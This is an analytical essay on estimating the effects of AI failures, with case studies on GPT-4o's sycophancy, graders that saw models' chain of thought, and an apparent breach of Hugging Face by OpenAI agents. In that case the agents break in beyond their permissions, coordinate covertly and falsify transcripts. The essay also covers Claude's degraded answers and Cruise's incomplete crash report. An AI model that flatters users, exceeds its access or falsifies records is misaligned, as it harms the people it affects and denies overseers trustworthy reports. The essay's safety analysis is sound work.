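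Finding nothing in the database is weak evidence that a condition is not credible. The database covers only publicly documented events, and its editors usually exclude model errors that occur only in testing. They also count an event as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm. One of the guide's examples qualifies because a worker cuts the power to a robot that is behaving dangerously. The event usually wouldn't qualify if the robot detected its own abnormal movement and shut down. This rule is reasonable for a database of harms, but it leaves out events that could have injured someone if one safeguard had been disabled.

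### When safeguards fail together

Developers often rely on several safeguards so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, an approach known as defence in depth. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), both Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe it as part of their safety work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that multiplying the safeguards' failure rates gives the correct combined failure rate only if the safeguards fail independently.

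Suppose the discharge tool's developer adds a second AI model that checks each summary after the pharmacist. Pharmacists miss 5% of omissions, and tests show that the second model misses 10%. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.5%, so 2 of the 400 omissions would reach patients.

Now suppose that 40 of the 400 are hard to spot, perhaps because another clinic prescribed the medicine and it appears only in an old letter. Both checks do worse on these:

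| Kind of omission | Number | Pharmacists miss | Second model misses | Omissions that pass both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 360 | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Hard to spot | 40 | 41% | 55% | 9.0 |
| All | 400 | 5% | 10% | 9.2 |

About nine patients would be affected, more than four times the number from simple multiplication. The overall failure rates are still 5% and 10%, and neither check influences the other. The checks fail together because the same cases are difficult for both. As in an event tree, the second failure rate has to be the rate *on the omissions that pharmacists missed*, which is 46% here.

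This pattern is well documented in software. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Nogueira and colleagues later found the same for code written by twelve AI models across 224 problems. Combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. A second model is therefore not necessarily an independent check just because it comes from another company.

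A single event can also disable several safeguards at once. If the pharmacist and the second model both check the summary against the same medicine list, neither will catch a mistake that comes from an error in that list. On a public holiday, the pharmacist and the person who would have noticed a rise in complaints may both be absent. An investigator who removes one safeguard from a scenario then needs to ask which others the same cause would remove.

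Developers will often have no data on joint failures, but they can still give a range. If the second model works independently of the pharmacists, 2 omissions get through, and if it catches nothing that the pharmacists missed, 20 do. Reporting "between 2 and 20" is much better than reporting 2. The NRC's floor on combined human error serves a similar purpose.

### How far to take the scenarios

One objection is that investigators have no clear point at which to stop imagining scenarios. Ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and an investigator can make almost any fault look catastrophic by assuming that one more safeguard fails.

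*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) says that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation, and calls instead for vehicle tests that cover the essential scenarios in the original design. An incident investigator can similarly change one condition at a time, then combine only those that share a cause or occur together in the records. The NRC also limits the work, since it doesn't ask for extraordinary studies.

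The tests of credibility keep the list of cases short, but applying them still takes judgment, and a developer that makes those judgments can leave out embarrassing cases. It should therefore list the cases it considered and rejected, with a reason for each, so that customers can point out any that match their own conditions, such as a night shift. It would be better still for someone outside the company to choose the cases before seeing any results.

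The other objection is that worst cases mislead readers. ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes a method for ranking aviation events in which assessors consider the most credible accident outcome rather than the worst one. Grimsey, a consultant at the aviation safety firm Baines Simmons, explains that if assessors used the worst credible outcome, every event would be in the top row of the severity scale. The ranking would then be little help in deciding which events need attention first.

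That is a good argument about ranking, but some readers of an incident report are in circumstances unlike those of the incident, and a typical outcome may not describe their situation. An alarming number without context would mislead them, so the report should present the serious case alongside what actually happened and say how common the conditions for the serious case are. Often nobody will know how likely that case is. Khlaaf treats estimating the probability of AI failures as an open problem, and a developer that can't estimate it should say so instead of implying that the case is either typical or negligible.

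For the discharge tool, the result could fit in one paragraph:

"We estimate that about 20 patients missed an important medicine. If hospitals end weekend pharmacy checks, as they plan to, the same fault would affect about 77 patients over 90 days. This assumes that omissions are as common at weekends as on weekdays, and that weekday pharmacists still catch 95% of them. In a hospital with no pharmacist check, the fault would affect about 2 in every 1,000 patients. We have not tested the tool on records in languages other than English."

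## Assessing the effect on different groups of users

An average across all patients can hide serious harm to a small group, even if every hospital has the same safeguards. Suppose 2% of the 200,000 patients in the discharge-summary example, or 4,000 people, have kidney disease. If the fault harmed 3% of them and nobody else, it would harm 120 people, or 0.06% of all patients. The developer could truthfully report that 99.94% of patients were unharmed, but that figure would be of little use to patients with kidney disease, whose risk was 3%.

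Averages can hide unequal exposure too. Teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI figures in The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. But up to 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, and a fault that appears only in long conversations would mostly affect that group.

Some groups are more exposed to a failure. Kidney patients often take many medicines, so the discharge tool has more chances to leave one out. A group can also be more sensitive to the same error. A week without a diuretic, a drug that removes excess fluid, might cause swollen ankles in one patient but lead to a hospital admission for another whose kidneys are failing. Some people are also less able to notice the error. Someone who sorts their own tablets every morning may spot that one is missing, while someone with dementia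 probably won't.

These differences multiply. Suppose that among 100,000 ordinary patients, the tool leaves out a medicine for 100, 20 of them don't notice, and 2 of those 20 end up in hospital. In a group of the same size that is three times as exposed to the error, three times as likely to miss it and three times as sensitive to it, the tool would leave out a medicine for 300, 180 of them wouldn't notice, and 54 of those 180 would end up in hospital. That is 27 times the ordinary rate, although each difference is only a factor of three.

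The people at risk may not be users. The discharge tool's users are hospital staff, and patients may never learn that the hospital used it. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template focuses narrowly on affected users, whereas the OECD's framework covers groups such as children. Their own template has separate entries for users and non-users, which would suit this case better.

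### The FDA's health hazard evaluation

The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to consider vulnerable groups whenever a company recalls a product or considers doing so. A committee of FDA scientists carries out a *health hazard evaluation* under section 7.41 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR 7.41), which PocketLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* reproduces. The committee must take six factors into account and can add others. An AI developer could apply them to the discharge tool like this:

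| Factor in 21 CFR 7.41 | Question about the discharge tool |
|---|---|
| Disease or injuries that have already occurred | Has any patient come to harm after missing a medicine? |
| Existing conditions that could contribute to a hazard | Which hospitals discharge patients without a pharmacist's check? |
| Hazard to the segments of the population exposed, especially those at greatest risk | What would the fault do to kidney patients, children or people with dementia? |
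| Seriousness of the hazard for those populations | Could an omission kill someone in this group? |
| Likelihood of the hazard | How often does an omission reach a patient in this group? |
| Immediate or long-range consequences | Could the harm appear months later, such as a stroke? |

Only the first factor is limited to actual consequences, so a committee that finds no injuries must still assess the other five. For the second, the committee must support its conclusions as completely as possible with scientific documentation, or state that they are the opinion of whoever made them. AI developers could easily adopt this rule. A claim that kidney patients were at no greater risk deserves much more weight if reviewers checked 600 of their summaries than if it is an engineer's opinion.

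The third factor matters most for small groups. Undeclared peanut in a biscuit is harmless to most people who eat it but can kill someone with an allergy. Someone evaluating its effect on the average consumer would rate it as nearly harmless.

According to FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification*, the FDA uses the evaluation to put the recall in one of three classes. Class I is the most serious. The class helps people decide how urgently to act, but it doesn't identify the group in danger. An AI developer should therefore publish its assessment of each group as well as any overall rating.

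The next section of the regulations, 21 CFR 7.42, requires whoever plans the recall to consider how obvious the defect is to the consumer, according to a copy on the legal website Chan Robles. Anyone can see a cracked bottle, but hardly anyone could tell that a tablet contains the wrong dose. A medicine missing from a list of twelve is closer to the second case.

New information can also change the assessment. Under an FDA recall manual archived in 2008, staff are to forward information that arrives during a recall so that the committee can re-evaluate the hazard. An AI developer could likewise reassess an incident's effect if, for example, a clinic reports two affected kidney patients after the first review found none.

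The regulation is only a partial model for AI because it doesn't specify how small a segment has to be before the committee can ignore it, or how much evidence each segment needs. The evaluators also work for the regulator, whereas AI developers usually assess their own failures.

### What 60 kidney patients can show

The reviewers in the discharge example checked 3,000 random summaries and found no dangerous omission that had reached a patient. About 60 of those summaries would belong to kidney patients. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the rate of such omissions is 3/60, or 5%, for kidney patients. This is 50 times the 0.1% bound for all patients, so the review provides much weaker evidence about kidney patients.

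The two bounds represent the same number of people, since 5% of 4,000 kidney patients and 0.1% of 200,000 patients are both 200. So the review can't rule out that the fault affected 200 patients, all with kidney disease. If the reviewers catch only 60% of omissions, both bounds rise to about 333 patients, which is more than 8% of the kidney patients.

The uncertainty is greater for narrower groups. If a tenth of the kidney patients can't read the language of their summary, the sample contains about six such people. The rule of three doesn't work for so few, but if none of the six was harmed, the exact calculation, 1 − 0.05^(1/6), gives an upper bound of 39% on the rate of harm. The developer could truthfully say that it found no harm in this group, but it would know almost nothing about how often harm occurs there.

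The solution is to sample the group more heavily, which statisticians call *oversampling*. The reviewers could still check 3,000 summaries but draw 600 of them from kidney patients:

| Sample | Kidney patients checked | Upper bound for them | Others checked | Upper bound for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 60 | 5% | 2,940 | 0.10% |
| Oversampled | 600 | 0.5% | 2,400 | 0.13% |

The bound for kidney patients becomes ten times tighter, and the bound for everyone else gets only slightly looser. The reviewers could also check all 4,000 kidney patients, which would take about 670 hours at ten minutes each.

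If reviewers oversample one group and find cases, they have to correct for the unequal sampling when they estimate the total. Suppose they find six cases among the 600 kidney patients and two among the 2,400 others. Kidney patients are 20% of this sample but only 2% of all 200,000 patients. Calculating each group separately gives 40 affected kidney patients and about 163 others, or about 203 in total. Applying the combined rate of eight in 3,000 to all patients would give about 533, which is more than two and a half times too high.

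### Choosing the groups

A developer can't oversample every group, and the more groups it tests, the more likely it is to find an apparent effect by chance. If it runs independent significance tests on 20 groups that the fault didn't affect, there is about a 64% chance that at least one result will have a p-value below 0.05. A developer could also miss a real effect by splitting an affected group into parts too small for the tests to detect it.

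Upper bounds need a similar adjustment. To be 95% confident that 20 bounds all hold, the developer can allow each one only about a 0.25% chance of being wrong. If *n* summaries contain no cases, the bound is then about 6/*n*, rather than the 3/*n* given by the rule of three. The developer therefore needs twice as many summaries from each group to get the same bound.

The developer should therefore choose a short list of groups before seeing any outcomes, and explain why each is likely to be more exposed, more sensitive or less able to notice the error. Surveys can help identify these groups. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, in which 13.1% consulted generative AI for mental health advice, including 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, so the developer of a chatbot that gave bad mental health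 advice would have good reason to examine young adults separately. A developer can still report a surprising result in a group it had not planned to examine, as long as it says so and tests the result on new data.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests that measure the average effect on users can miss a failure that is most dangerous to a few. The overly agreeable update described earlier was to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour.

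OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as an extra training signal. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) in check. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

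Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety tests covered questions about suicide and health but focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. None of the required tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance but had not yet made that research part of the release process. The only warning came from expert testers, who were uneasy about the new version, but OpenAI overruled them.

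The A/B test was poorly suited to finding harm in a small group. OpenAI doesn't say how many people took part, but if 10,000 did and 0.15% of them were having conversations about suicide, that would be 15 people. Even if all 15 had gone from liking the model to disliking it, the approval rate would have dropped by only 0.15 percentage points.

A larger trial wouldn't necessarily have helped, because it would still have measured whether users liked the answers. Someone in distress may like an answer that agrees with them, so the users least able to notice the harm could have improved the test result.

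OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. That was quick, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week, so the update could have reached a very large number of people in a few days. Neither of OpenAI's explanations estimates how many people the update harmed or identifies which groups they belonged to.

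OpenAI later said that one of its biggest lessons was recognising how many people now used ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". It had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus. By April 2025, asking for personal advice was part of normal operation, not an off-nominal condition, so OpenAI should have tested it whether or not anyone had thought of sycophancy. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

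Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises an October 2026 report by The Wall Street Journal, which counted at least 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. The newspaper also linked at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting to long ChatGPT conversations in the previous year. Those links don't establish that the chatbot caused the deaths, and they aren't specific to the few days of the April update.

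OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. It says its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. This test at least represents people at high risk instead of the average user. But if failures were independent, a conversation with 100 responses would have about a 63% chance of at least one failure. If failures cluster, fewer people would see any, but each of those people would see more of them on average.

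### How many ChatGPT users show signs of distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave estimates of how many people show signs of a crisis in a given week. The table converts them into people for two totals of weekly users:

| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 900 million |
|---|---|---|---|
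| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The smaller total comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, and the larger from NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), which still used the 0.15% estimate in August 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published a newer rate, so the last column assumes that the rates have stayed the same even though ChatGPT and its users have changed.

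OpenAI produced the estimates by writing detailed definitions of concerning conversations, having outside mental health experts review the definitions, and looking for real conversations that matched them. It called the analysis initial and warned that small differences in measurement could change the results significantly. It also said that it has to accept some false positives to detect a useful share of these rare conversations.

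Even when the false positive rate is very low, false positives can make up much of the total. Suppose that 800,000 of 800 million users had conversations about suicidal plans, and OpenAI's system detected 80% of them, or 640,000. If it also wrongly flagged 0.07% of everyone else, that would add about 560,000 people, for a total of 1.2 million. Nearly half of the people flagged would be false positives, and the system would have missed 160,000 people who did have such conversations. OpenAI doesn't give its system's actual error rates or say whether it corrected the estimates for them.

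The three rows also overlap, so a reader can't add them. Depending on the overlap, between 0.15% and 0.37% of users show at least one sign (1.2 million to about 3 million of 800 million users). A reader also can't multiply a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly one, because some people will appear in many weeks.

The estimates describe how many people may be vulnerable, not how many ChatGPT harmed. OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 cut responses that fell short of its standards for suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%, but it doesn't give the rate in real use before or after, so readers can't work out how many people still receive such responses. If 10% of 1.2 million people had received one each week before the update, and the number of people fell by the same 65%, 42,000 would still receive one. With a starting rate of 1%, the number would be 4,200.

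OpenAI also oversamples, testing its models on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Only 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts, so a random sample would need about two million messages to include 1,000 such messages. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult conversations do not represent ordinary use. What counts as a bad response is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time.

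### Studying vulnerable groups without intrusive data

The best evidence about vulnerable people is often in their most private data. NPR describes a 29-year-old woman who died by suicide in February 2025, before the GPT-4o update. She had told ChatGPT things that she hadn't told her parents, her best friend or her therapist. Her parents learned of the conversations only months later, when the friend asked to see her laptop and found them. This does not show whether the chatbot contributed to her death, but a developer that waited for complaints would have received none from them during those months.

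Sidhu and colleagues recommend that developers avoid collecting health data and other sensitive information unless it is essential. Removing names isn't enough, since attackers can sometimes work out who the data describe. But they acknowledge that an investigator may be unable to reconstruct an incident if the developer has kept too little detail.

Some methods need less data. Hospitals already know which patients have kidney disease, so they could send the developer only the number of kidney patients checked and the number affected. Even these totals can identify someone if a hospital has only one kidney patient, so it would be safer for several hospitals to combine their totals before sending them.

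The developer could also run the faulty tool on invented patient records, with and without kidney disease and its usual medicines. This would measure only exposure, not how badly an omission would hurt someone or whether they would notice it.

Outsiders can do something similar with test accounts. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, created more than a dozen to test ChatGPT for Teens, a version with parental controls. It found that parents often received late alerts, or none, when the accounts discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, the Indian Express reports. OpenAI replied that linking parent and teen accounts can take hours and that much of the testing may have ended before the controls were active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. A test with so few accounts can reveal a possible weakness, but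 not how often alerts fail for real families.

Surveys can protect people's privacy by adding randomness to their answers. In one method, everyone is asked whether they belong to a group and privately tosses a coin. They answer "yes" if it lands heads and truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then reveals little about the person who gave it, but the researcher can still estimate the group's size. If 51% answer "yes", about 2% of people belong to the group. However, the method is imprecise for small groups. With 10,000 respondents, the plausible range for that 2% estimate would be about 0% to 4%.

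Privacy is one obstacle, but Mills Rodrigo attributes much of the lack of knowledge about AI and mental health to "intentional opacity" by large technology companies. A company that can't release conversations could still let independent researchers run agreed calculations on them and publish the totals.

### When group membership is unknown

If a developer can't tell who belongs to a group, it can still calculate a worst case from the group's size. In the discharge example, the fault could have affected up to 200 patients, and all of them might have kidney disease. If kidney patients make up 2% of discharges, the bound for them is 0.1% divided by 2%, or 5%. The reviewers got the same bound when they knew which 60 patients in the sample had kidney disease. When a random sample contains no cases, knowing who belongs to the group doesn't tighten the bound, but it does let the reviewers oversample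 the group.

The developer could write, "Our records do not show which patients had kidney disease. If they were 2% of patients, the fault could have affected up to 5% of them (95% confidence)." The statement "We found no evidence of greater harm to any group" would also be true, but much less informative.

Errors in estimating which group users belong to can also hide differences between groups. ChatGPT for Teens turns on automatically if age information or an age estimate indicates that a user is under 18. Suppose 100,000 of a million users are teenagers, and a failure harms 1% of them and 0.1% of adults. If the age estimate correctly flags 70% of the teenagers but also flags 5% of the adults, the measured rates would be about 0.65% for flagged users and 0.13% for the rest. The tenfold difference would look about fivefold, and 300 of the 1,000 harmed teenagers would be counted as adults.

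Developers could use the "known, estimated or unknown" labels from the template by Sidhu and colleagues for each group, and give the error rates behind any estimate. A developer that has neither identified a group nor tested how the failure affects it should say so: "We did not test how this failure affects people in a mental health crisis, so our findings do not apply to them."

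## How AI developers have justified their claims of limited effect

OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless-taxi company Cruise have each reported failures of their own systems to the public or a regulator. The evidence supports their claims about the effects of those failures much better in some reports than in others.

### OpenAI's graders and the models' reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is called the *chain of thought*. Developers read it, or have another model read it, for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If a company scores a model on its reasoning during training, the model may learn to write whatever scores well, which makes the text less informative. Companies therefore try to avoid scoring models on their reasoning.

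In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a *grader* scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI graders had mistakenly been shown the reasoning of some of its recent models. It found the error by building a detection system and running it on past training. OpenAI concluded that the error was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on *monitorability*, meaning how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning. Redwood Research reviewed the evidence and mostly agreed.

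OpenAI had two main lines of evidence. Seeing the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and the models' results on a test of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected part of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its test result, but it did not do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but the grader comparison could miss a small one. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with "blind" graders, which didn't see it, about as often as two blind graders with slightly different instructions agreed with each other. Redwood points out that the two blind graders could plausibly disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions were worded differently. In that case, the comparison could not show whether seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores.

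Whether a 1% effect matters depends on the amount of training. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

10 trillion × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

The amount of training involved could plausibly be greater than in almost any of the research on how quickly monitorability declines. OpenAI knows the amount but withheld it because it is commercially sensitive. Redwood considers it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post.

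The monitorability test might miss a change in something the model writes very rarely. Redwood imagines that the reasoning changed the score in only 0.1% of the affected attempts, because only those contained a worrying statement. That would be 1.5 in 100,000 of all attempts (Redwood's review gives 1.5 in 10,000, apparently a slip). The model might stop making such statements without its test result changing. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought this was unlikely, but could not share their reasons.

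OpenAI also ran experiments to see how much training of this kind it takes to change a model's reasoning. In all but one experiment, the error affected more samples than it had in any released model. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties that OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But rare statements may change at a different rate, and Redwood would like to see experiments on those.

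Redwood's reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the concern that the error had added. If the error had raised the reviewer's estimate of some risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the evidence would bring it back down to 1.2 in 1,000. The 80% figure is a personal judgement, but it is more informative than "no substantial effect" because readers can see from it that some concern remains.

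Much of that remaining concern is about consequences that OpenAI's post did not emphasise. The reviewer tentatively estimated a 3% chance that the models had learned not to mention misaligned goals or similar things. Even if they had, their reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. But OpenAI might have lost evidence that something was wrong with the models, and the problem could spread because companies train some new models partly on the outputs of older ones. A full assessment would therefore have to cover later models as well as those OpenAI had already released.

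How convincing the post is also depends on how a reader treats the missing information. Redwood tried three approaches:

- If the missing facts probably favour OpenAI, its conclusion looks very reasonable.
- If readers ignore claims for which OpenAI shares no evidence, it looks a bit worse.
- If readers assume that OpenAI chose what to report in order to persuade them, the post is "absolutely not convincing".

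As Redwood suggested, it would have helped to report the average change in score from seeing the reasoning, divided by the ordinary spread of scores. OpenAI could presumably publish that ratio without revealing how much it trains its models.

### Anthropic's repeated errors

Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* brings together three cases that Anthropic had disclosed in separate documents about different models:

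| Models | What happened | Share of training affected |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | Anthropic seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid exposing the reasoning | Redwood gives no figure |
| Opus 4.6 | A technical error, mostly near the end of training | Less than 0.01% of samples |
| Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Another technical error, unnoticed for a long time | About 8% of episodes (for Mythos Preview) |

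Comparing the cases makes it much easier to ask why Anthropic's response to one error did not prevent the next, which is the kind of question nuclear event reports are supposed to address. All three errors exposed reasoning that should have been kept out of the scores. This shared result weakens any argument a developer might make that the cases are unrelated because their causes differ.

Redwood suggests that someone who checked 100 random samples of what the graders received would probably have caught the largest error. If 8% of samples were faulty, the chance of seeing none in 100 would be 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the smaller error. By the rule of three, a check would need about 30,000 samples to have a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 0.01% of them. A small error can still matter if it occurs at an influential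 point in training, so Redwood suggests focusing some checks on those points.

Redwood thinks these errors show that Anthropic's processes are not reliable enough for the pace of progress the company expects. It does not treat them as typical of Anthropic's safety work, because Anthropic's risk assessment relied little on the chain of thought.

In the same article, Redwood praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI's own error became public later. Outsiders had no good way to detect it, since even OpenAI found it only by scanning past training runs.

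### Anthropic's degraded answers in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made its answers worse. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes an early statement from Anthropic that one fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests to its Sonnet 4 model, with the impact increasing from August 29. The following week, the company published much more detail in Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025):

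| Fault | Models affected | Exposure that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 0.8% of requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters and errors in answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | No share given |
| A software bug in choosing the next word | Haiku 3.5, possibly some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | No share given |

For the first fault, Anthropic also reported that about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The share of people affected can be much higher than the share of requests affected because one person can send many requests. If each request independently has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance that at least one will be. At 16%, someone who sends only two requests has about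 the same chance.

However, once a conversation had reached the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so errors tended to come in runs. Suppose 1,000 people send 100 requests each, and 0.8% of the total, or 800 requests, go wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, they affect about 550 people, most of them only once or twice. If each affected person gets 20 errors in a row, they affect 40 people.

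A fault that gives a few users many bad answers each could be worse than one that gives far more users a single bad answer. Anthropic says that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, but it may not do so for someone who gets 20 bad answers in a row. To judge the effect, a reader would therefore need to know how many users had one bad answer, how many had ten, and so on. The 30% figure is much more informative than "a small percentage", but it covers only Claude Code users and does not show how badly the fault affected each of them.

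Anthropic openly acknowledged that its detection had been weak. Users began to complain in early August, but the company did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its routine evaluations had missed the problem, and its privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. So for most of August, Anthropic could have truthfully reported that its tests showed no loss of quality. It has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones.

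It also traced the third fault to an earlier one. In December 2024, engineers had added a workaround for a related bug. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed a deeper bug that the workaround had been hiding. An account like this helps readers understand why an earlier correction failed. But Anthropic could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4, so it is unclear whether that model was affected.

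The postmortem does not describe what the bad answers led to. A programmer can usually fix a syntax error in a few minutes, but a subtle mistake could end up in software that other people rely on. Anthropic also does not assess other conditions, although the incident shows why they matter. The wrong-server fault affected 0.8% of requests until a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. An engineer who had found the fault in mid-August and considered only the current figure would have badly underestimated how many requests it could affect.

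Outsiders could check very little of this. Users could look back at their own conversations, but only Anthropic knew which requests had gone to which servers, and it names no outside reviewer. Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it publicly corrected its account on September 12 by adding Opus 3 to the affected models. Anthropic had also initially described the wrong-server fault as resolved, with an end date of September 4. According to the postmortem, Anthropic deployed the fix that day, but it did not reach all of the company's own platform until September 16.

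### The Hugging Face incident

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published its technical report on how its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a security test in July. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood published a joint report on the same day, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The two reports answer different questions:

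| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's customers | No impact on customer data, product functionality or availability | Did not assess |
| Hugging Face | Agents compromised parts of its production systems and took some private data and code | About 700 agents joined the attack; did not assess the extent of the compromise |
| Records of what agents did | None of the observed attempts at tampering affected the logs that graders or monitors see | Agents had falsified about 7% of the transcripts in some places |
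| Behaviour under other conditions | Production safeguards would greatly reduce the risk | Did not assess whether agents would have done worse |

OpenAI's claim of no impact on customers is precise about which harms it covers, but it is narrow, because the main victim was another company. OpenAI makes the claim in its introduction without saying there which records it searched or what those searches could have missed. The claim may well be true, since the agents were working in a research environment, but METR and Redwood did not check it, so their report is not evidence for it.

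OpenAI says it has "not identified evidence" of any effect on a company it calls Organization 1 beyond the agents' use of one customer's account. It also quotes Modal, a cloud provider, confirming that nobody had compromised Modal's platform. The claim about Modal is better supported because Modal can examine its own systems, while the strength of the claim about Organization 1 depends on which records OpenAI could see.

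The clearest disagreement is about falsified records. METR and Redwood found that in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, the record of an agent's action did not match what it had done. They saw only small tests that were easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs differ from the transcripts METR and Redwood received. OpenAI's report does not clarify whether they do, and METR and Redwood had not seen the report before publication. This matters because any conclusion about what the agents did depends on accurate records.

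OpenAI assessed the incident under other conditions, but most were milder. The agents had run without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding a product's standing instructions and software reduced the tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that a second model, which reviews risky actions in its coding product, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

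These results help OpenAI's customers, but a hundredfold drop in that tendency may not reduce the harm a hundredfold. The agents recruited one another, so a single agent that found a way in could have shared it with hundreds of others. The results also don't show what would have happened if the agents had found more valuable data or if Hugging Face had taken longer to shut them out, which is the more worrying question. OpenAI does recognise a wider danger. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it calls the incident a "warning shot" and expects many other models to reach similar capabilities soon. This warning is sensible but too general to replace an assessment of specific cases.

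OpenAI's report is strongest on earlier events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses details provided by OpenAI to describe several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, responders traced a security alert to an evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its security evaluations on July 7.

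The advice on June 27 amounted to a claim of limited effect, made quickly and inside the company. An assessment of what the same agents could do with more time or better access might have led to a different decision. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance. A record of similar past events is therefore useful to people inside a company as well as to outsiders.

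### Cruise's incomplete crash reports

Cruise's report of a crash omitted the most important fact, that its driverless car had dragged a pedestrian. On October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman and knocked her into the car's path. According to prosecutors quoted in Local News Matters' *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car* (2024), the car ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over without detecting that she was underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet.

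Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. NHTSA found that two of the company's reports left out what happened after the collision. A reader of those reports could have blamed the woman's injuries mainly on the other driver.

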